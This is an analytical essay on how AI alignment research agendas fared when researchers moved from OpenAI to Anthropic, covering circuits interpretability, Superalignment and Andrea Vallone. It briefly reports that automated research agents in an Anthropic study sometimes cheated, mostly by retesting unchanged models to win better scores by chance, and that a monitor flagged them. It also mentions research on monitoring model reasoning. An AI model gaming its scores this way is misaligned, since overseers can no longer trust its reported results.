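In an invented example, rebuilding the software takes four months, getting compute and access to the model takes two, and both can happen at once. A team of six that moves together can restart in four months. If Ruth moves alone, she needs three months to hire people and another six for them to learn to work together, while they also rebuild the software. She restarts after nine months, five months later than the whole team would.

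| What agents can do | All six move | Ruth moves alone | Advantage of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 4 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| Rebuild the software in one month | 2 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| Also replace most of the colleagues Ruth would hire | 2 months | 4 months | 2 months |

In the second row, the team only has to wait for compute, while Ruth still has to hire people and get used to them. In the third row, she needs only one month to hire a couple of people and three to get used to them. Faster coding makes the team more valuable as long as Ruth still needs colleagues to argue with, and less valuable once agents can replace those colleagues. The evidence up to late 2026 fits the second row better, since agents have been much better at engineering than at judging open-ended research. That could change quickly, and Anthropic suggests that good research judgement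 may be another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire.

Automation may also affect how well colleagues get to know each other. One Anthropic employee said work had run on "a gift economy of small favors", such as helping someone get a script to run, and called each request that now goes to Claude a lost chance to collaborate. Those favours are also how Priya would have learned what Jonas worries about. If the employee's experience is typical, researchers who began working together after agents took over such tasks will know less about each other than their years on the same team suggest. A team formed in 2022 should then gain more from moving together than a team formed in 2026, even if each moves after the same amount of time together.

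## Moves of alignment researchers compared with the predictions

Two group departures of alignment researchers from OpenAI allow a rough check of the seven predictions. Several employees left in 2020–21 to found Anthropic, and others left around the time OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024. Author lists show who kept working on the same questions, and where. They can omit people who moved but wrote no papers, and they sometimes include people who contributed little.

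### The circuits line

Circuits is an approach to interpretability that began at OpenAI and continued at Anthropic. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that people can understand a neural network by studying the connections between its neurons. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that does a recognizable job, such as detecting curves in a picture. They studied InceptionV1, an older image-recognition model with about 10,000 neurons, and thought that other models would contain similar circuits. All six authors were at OpenAI. Their article opened a series with nine listed participants in the online journal Distill.

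Anthropic grew out of a group that objected to OpenAI's more commercial focus after Microsoft became involved in 2019, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic*. The group started its own lab, so this was a spin-off rather than a lift-out. Its first circuits paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, December 2021), applied the circuits approach to transformers, the type of network used in chatbots.

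That paper has 25 authors, and only Chris Olah was also among the nine participants in the original series. The 2020 article has six authors, who form 15 pairs, and no pair appears together on the 2021 paper. By April 2024 one pair, Olah and Shan Carter, had reunited and were both writing for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

The research agenda nevertheless continued after the move. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, its index of this research, Anthropic describes the work on transformers as building heavily on the Distill series. The questions are recognizably the same, as is the aim of working out a model's algorithm from its internal connections. The style of publishing also carried over. Distill had invited short, early-stage articles on single circuits, and Anthropic asks readers to treat its updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. By the time the AI safety podcast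 AXRP (2023) interviewed Neel Nanda in early 2023, the group had also published a paper on induction heads, parts of a transformer that help it continue patterns it has seen earlier in a text. This line of research extends to a paper by Gurnee and colleagues in July 2026.

This is evidence against the view that an agenda can move only with its team. One experienced person, together with published articles and capable new colleagues, was apparently enough. Like the football coach who can teach every position, Olah may have known every part of the work well enough to teach it. This agenda was also unusually easy to move because little of what the researchers needed had to stay at OpenAI. InceptionV1 was not an OpenAI secret, and the first work at Anthropic used small toy models. The researchers did need new software, and by the end of 2021 Anthropic had described Garcon, its tool for interpretability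 on large models.

However, Olah already knew people at Anthropic when he arrived. Dario Amodei and Sam McCandlish, two of its founders, are also authors of the 2021 paper. A researcher whose co-authors run the company should have less trouble getting compute than a newcomer who has to explain the work to managers. So a team did move, but it was mainly one that could support interpretability research rather than the one that had been doing it.

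The case also provides little evidence about speed, the subject of the first prediction. The new group published its framework within about a year of the lab's founding. The original six might have needed only four months, or they might have kept working on image models and turned to language later.

Nanda's career is a second example of one person carrying the approach. He worked with Olah at Anthropic, then left to do independent research, and was about to join an interpretability team at DeepMind when the podcast came out. Like the laser builders, he had learned the work beside someone who already knew it. But DeepMind already had that team, so his arrival alone can't explain the team's work.

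### Interpretability at OpenAI after the founders left

OpenAI also continued interpretability research. The Distill series ran until April 2021, and in 2023 OpenAI made automated interpretability one of Superalignment's aims. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, which ML Anthology lists among Jan Leike's publications, was presented at a conference in 2025. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks down a larger model's internal activity into separate features, ideally ones that people can recognize. Gabriel Goh, one of the paper's nine authors, had also helped write the 2020 article.

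Olah at Anthropic and Goh at OpenAI each continued related work with mostly different colleagues. That fits the prediction that a source lab keeps a version of an agenda when someone who understands it stays. It doesn't show that Goh was the reason, since his coauthors could have learned the approach from published work, including Anthropic's. The method had also changed, from tracing circuits neuron by neuron to looking for features with a sparse autoencoder. The two methods are related, but a lab could do one without having done the other.

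The paper is weaker evidence of what survived the later break-up of Superalignment. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, are among its authors, so at least part of the research was probably done before they left.

### Who followed Leike

OpenAI set up Superalignment in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company named Sutskever and Leike as the team's leaders and promised it 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured so far, to be used over four years. Its members came from the existing alignment team and elsewhere in the company. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that most of the earlier alignment team had joined. Some members had therefore known each other for longer than the ten months or so that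 the new team lasted.

When both leaders resigned in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would integrate the work across its research, according to Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024). Later that month Leike joined Anthropic to, in his words, "continue the superalignment mission" (Fortune, 2024). Data Phoenix reported that he was expected to manage Anthropic's existing researchers on scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people check work they can't easily evaluate themselves.

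Many colleagues left OpenAI in the same period. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, said that nearly half of the staff working on long-term AI risks had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). The Decoder gives his estimate as a fall from about 30 people to 16, and lists Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman among those who left. Kokotajlo said the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". If he is right, this was not a lift-out, even if several of them later took jobs at the same lab.

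Burns, Kirchner and Leike were three of the twelve researchers who wrote OpenAI's 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalization, which studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to this problem at Anthropic in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). Two of that paper's five authors, Kirchner and Leike, had worked on the 2023 paper. Schulman and Leike also co-wrote a 2025 paper, but co-authorship doesn't prove that two people had the same employer.

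The author lists firmly connect one colleague, Kirchner, to Leike's later work on weak-to-strong supervision. Others may have joined Anthropic and worked on something else. The lists also can't show whether Leike recruited Kirchner, whether they planned to leave together, or how closely they had worked before.

### Which of Superalignment's aims continued

Superalignment's main goal was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of compute to scale up its work. OpenAI also listed several kinds of research needed to train and check such a system. Leike gave a shorter list for his new team at Anthropic.

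| OpenAI's aim in July 2023 | On Leike's list in May 2024? | Anthropic's later work |
|---|---|---|
| Build an automated alignment researcher | Yes | Both 2026 studies of automated researchers |
| Scalable oversight | Yes | The April 2026 study uses a simplified version of the problem |
| Generalization to tasks people can't supervise | Yes, as weak-to-strong generalization | The April 2026 study |
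| Automated search for bad behaviour | No | The August 2026 study uses automated audits |
| Automated interpretability | No | Anthropic already had a separate interpretability team |
| Testing the methods on deliberately misaligned models | No | Not part of either study |

The closest match is the April study, in which agents scored 97% on weak-to-strong supervision. It keeps the 2023 paper's question and includes that paper's method as a baseline. The main change is that AI agents designed the experiments. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on mathematics (94%) and less well on coding (47%).

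The second study is less obviously a continuation of the agenda. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems to fix in small models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single processor, and shared the results on a forum.

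For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (trained model's score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model scores 0.4 before training and 0.7 afterwards, and could score at most 1, the method has closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across several tests. With three tests, closing 90% of the gap on two and none on the third gives an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't score well overall by neglecting one test.

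For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and luck helped the agents because their winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The researchers also worked on separate proposals rather than as a team, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents could replace a group whose members improve one another's ideas.

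The paper's opening sentence cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 work, and the project clearly continues the goal of automating alignment research. Of its three authors, only Kirchner had worked on OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper. Chen Yueh-Han came through Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Jiaxin Wen is at UC Berkeley. Leike isn't an author, and the acknowledgements don't mention him. This suggests that new people can pursue the agenda without its original leader doing the research, which is a good sign for its survival at Anthropic.

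The study leaves out the hardest part of the 2023 plan, though. Superalignment was meant to deal with systems whose work people can't reliably judge, while Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that existing tests can score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that important parts of alignment research lack such clear tests. People and agents could both miss the same error and become confident in a method that doesn't work. The August study's version on Anthropic's blog has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the study was limited to well-characterized failures.

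Even on these problems, the agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, most of which involved retesting an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. Someone still has to do the job that Jonas does in the imaginary team, even if software now does part of it.

Some evidence also suggests that the researchers had access to the people who train Anthropic's models. In one experiment, an agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. A research group needs considerable standing inside a lab to work on an unreleased version of a major model. But the experiment doesn't show that the training staff have changed how they work.

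It is also unclear how much of this work depended on Leike's arrival. In 2022, before OpenAI set up Superalignment, Anthropic researchers including Olah and Amodei had helped write a paper on measuring scalable oversight. The lab might have studied automated researchers anyway once its models became good enough. Leike may have helped it start sooner, improved the idea, or only given it a more prominent advocate.

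### What remained at OpenAI after Superalignment

For future research, Chen and colleagues suggest training automated researchers to make their reasoning easier to monitor. They cite *Monitoring monitorability*, a 2025 paper whose authors include Mia Glaese, who now leads research and safety at OpenAI, and Bowen Baker, who had written with Leike while Leike was there. Research on overseeing advanced AI thus continued at OpenAI after Superalignment, with at least one of Leike's old collaborators.

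The paper is better evidence that OpenAI kept some of the relevant people and concerns than that it continued Superalignment's programme. Monitoring what a model reveals about its reasoning is one way to supervise it, but it doesn't show whether a weaker model can train a stronger one.

The link also shows how published work can reach a rival lab without anyone moving. Anthropic researchers can build on an OpenAI paper, and OpenAI can use the agents' software from the August study, which Anthropic has released. The software records each agent's methods and results so that the others can build on them. This codifies much of their division of labour, which another lab can copy much more easily than the habits of six people who have worked together for years.

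### Andrea Vallone's move

In January 2026, Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic's alignment team. She had spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the Model Policy research team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Over her last year there, she led research on how models should respond when users show signs of emotional dependence or mental distress.

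Vallone would appear in employment records as having moved alone, but she reports to Leike, and the dates suggest that they overlapped at OpenAI for more than a year before he left. They may have hardly known each other. If they did work together, her move would resemble that of a scientist who joins an old co-author.

Vallone's agenda should be easier to move than one that requires special access to a model, since she can study conversations with any chatbot. She may still have left behind ChatGPT usage data and colleagues who knew how to interpret it. In autumn 2026, less than a year after her move, it was too soon to tell whether Anthropic would publish new work on her old questions or whether OpenAI's Model Policy team would keep studying them.

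| | Circuits | Superalignment | Vallone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be linked to the move | Olah, alongside founders who mostly came from other work | Leike and Kirchner, perhaps others | Vallone |
| Earlier time together | The original authors were publishing together by March 2020 | About ten months as Superalignment, longer for some | Three years at OpenAI, but no colleague is known to have moved with her |
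| Destination | A new lab | An established lab with related work | An established lab, under a former OpenAI manager |
| After about one year | A framework for studying transformers and a paper on induction heads | A paper on measuring hidden abilities in models | Too early to tell |
| After about two years | *Toy Models of Superposition*, on how a network can store more features than it has neurons | Two studies of automated researchers | Too early to tell |
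| At the source lab | Later interpretability work that included Goh | Related research on monitoring models | Not yet known |

The table gives little support to the idea that founding a lab preserves more routines than joining an established one. The circuits research moved to a new lab and Leike's research moved to an established one, and both continued. The circuits research may have kept more of its original style, but the original series was public, so anyone could have copied that style.

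### Teams broken up inside OpenAI

A lab can also split up a team without anyone changing employer. In the earlier sum, the separated team members lose T but keep G + F, because they still have the lab's models, its software and their knowledge of whom to ask for help. If their agenda stops, the reason can't be a lack of code or compute at a new employer. They may have lost the colleagues they needed, or managers may have given them other work.

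Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and distributed the staff among other teams. OpenAI reorganized another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. These cases would be useful comparisons if researchers knew what each person worked on afterwards, but a new job title doesn't show whether someone still has time for their old research questions. The two teams also aren't close matches for an interpretability group or Superalignment.

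In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain took over from him temporarily, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The reorganization changed the teams' standing with management, but if the teams stayed together, their members kept G, F and T.

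The change may make it easier for safety researchers to influence training, since the same executive oversees both groups, but harder for them to insist on a slow test when that executive wants to finish a model. Stan writes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had moved its safety organization under a research leader. Judging what happened to the teams' work will require later papers and accounts of decisions about particular models.

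### Why these cases can't test the predictions

Neither of the two older cases clearly shows an established research team moving intact. The founders of Anthropic moved as a group, but most of the original circuits authors didn't go with them. Superalignment broke up, and only one former co-author clearly reappears in Leike's later work on the team's central problem. These cases show that an agenda can continue without most of its team, but not whether it would have done better with the whole team.

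A comparison would need similar agendas, including some whose leaders moved alone, some whose teams moved intact, and some whose teams stayed where they were. Even a perfect pattern in four cases would be weak evidence. If there were two team moves and two solo moves, and exactly two of the four agendas survived, there would be a one in six chance that the survivors were the two team moves even if moving as a team made no difference.

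Successful moves are also easier to find than failed ones. Suppose that 20 researchers each leave a lab alone, and each has a one in ten chance of establishing the old lab's agenda elsewhere. On average, two will succeed. People will read their papers and interview them, while the other 18 may leave only a changed job title. Anyone who starts with the famous papers will think that solo moves succeed much more often than they do. The same could happen with team moves.

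Larger datasets don't yet solve this. In the October 2026 preprint *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues used a database of about 535 million employment records to study moves between 2010 and 2022. They identified AI jobs by searching job titles and descriptions for 213 terms, then counted how many people in those jobs moved from each firm to every other firm each year.

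The tenth of firms that hired the most AI workers made about 56% of the hires in 2010 and 73% in 2022. A firm's position in the hiring network also predicted its market value the following year, after controlling for the number of AI workers it employed. Companies may learn from the people they recruit, but promising companies may also attract both workers and investors.

Six people who moved from one firm to another in the same year count as six in this network, whether they were a close team or had never met. The study covers only publicly listed companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private in those years, should not appear. It treats all subsidiaries of one parent as a single firm, so a move between two of Google's AI labs would not count. The period it covers ends before Superalignment began.

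The underlying records include employers and dates, so researchers could still use them to look for people who left the same firm and joined the same new one within a few months. Shared papers could help separate close collaborators from people who had merely worked for the same large company. But to follow the collaborators' research agendas, someone would also have to read their later papers and judge whether the questions and methods were still the same.
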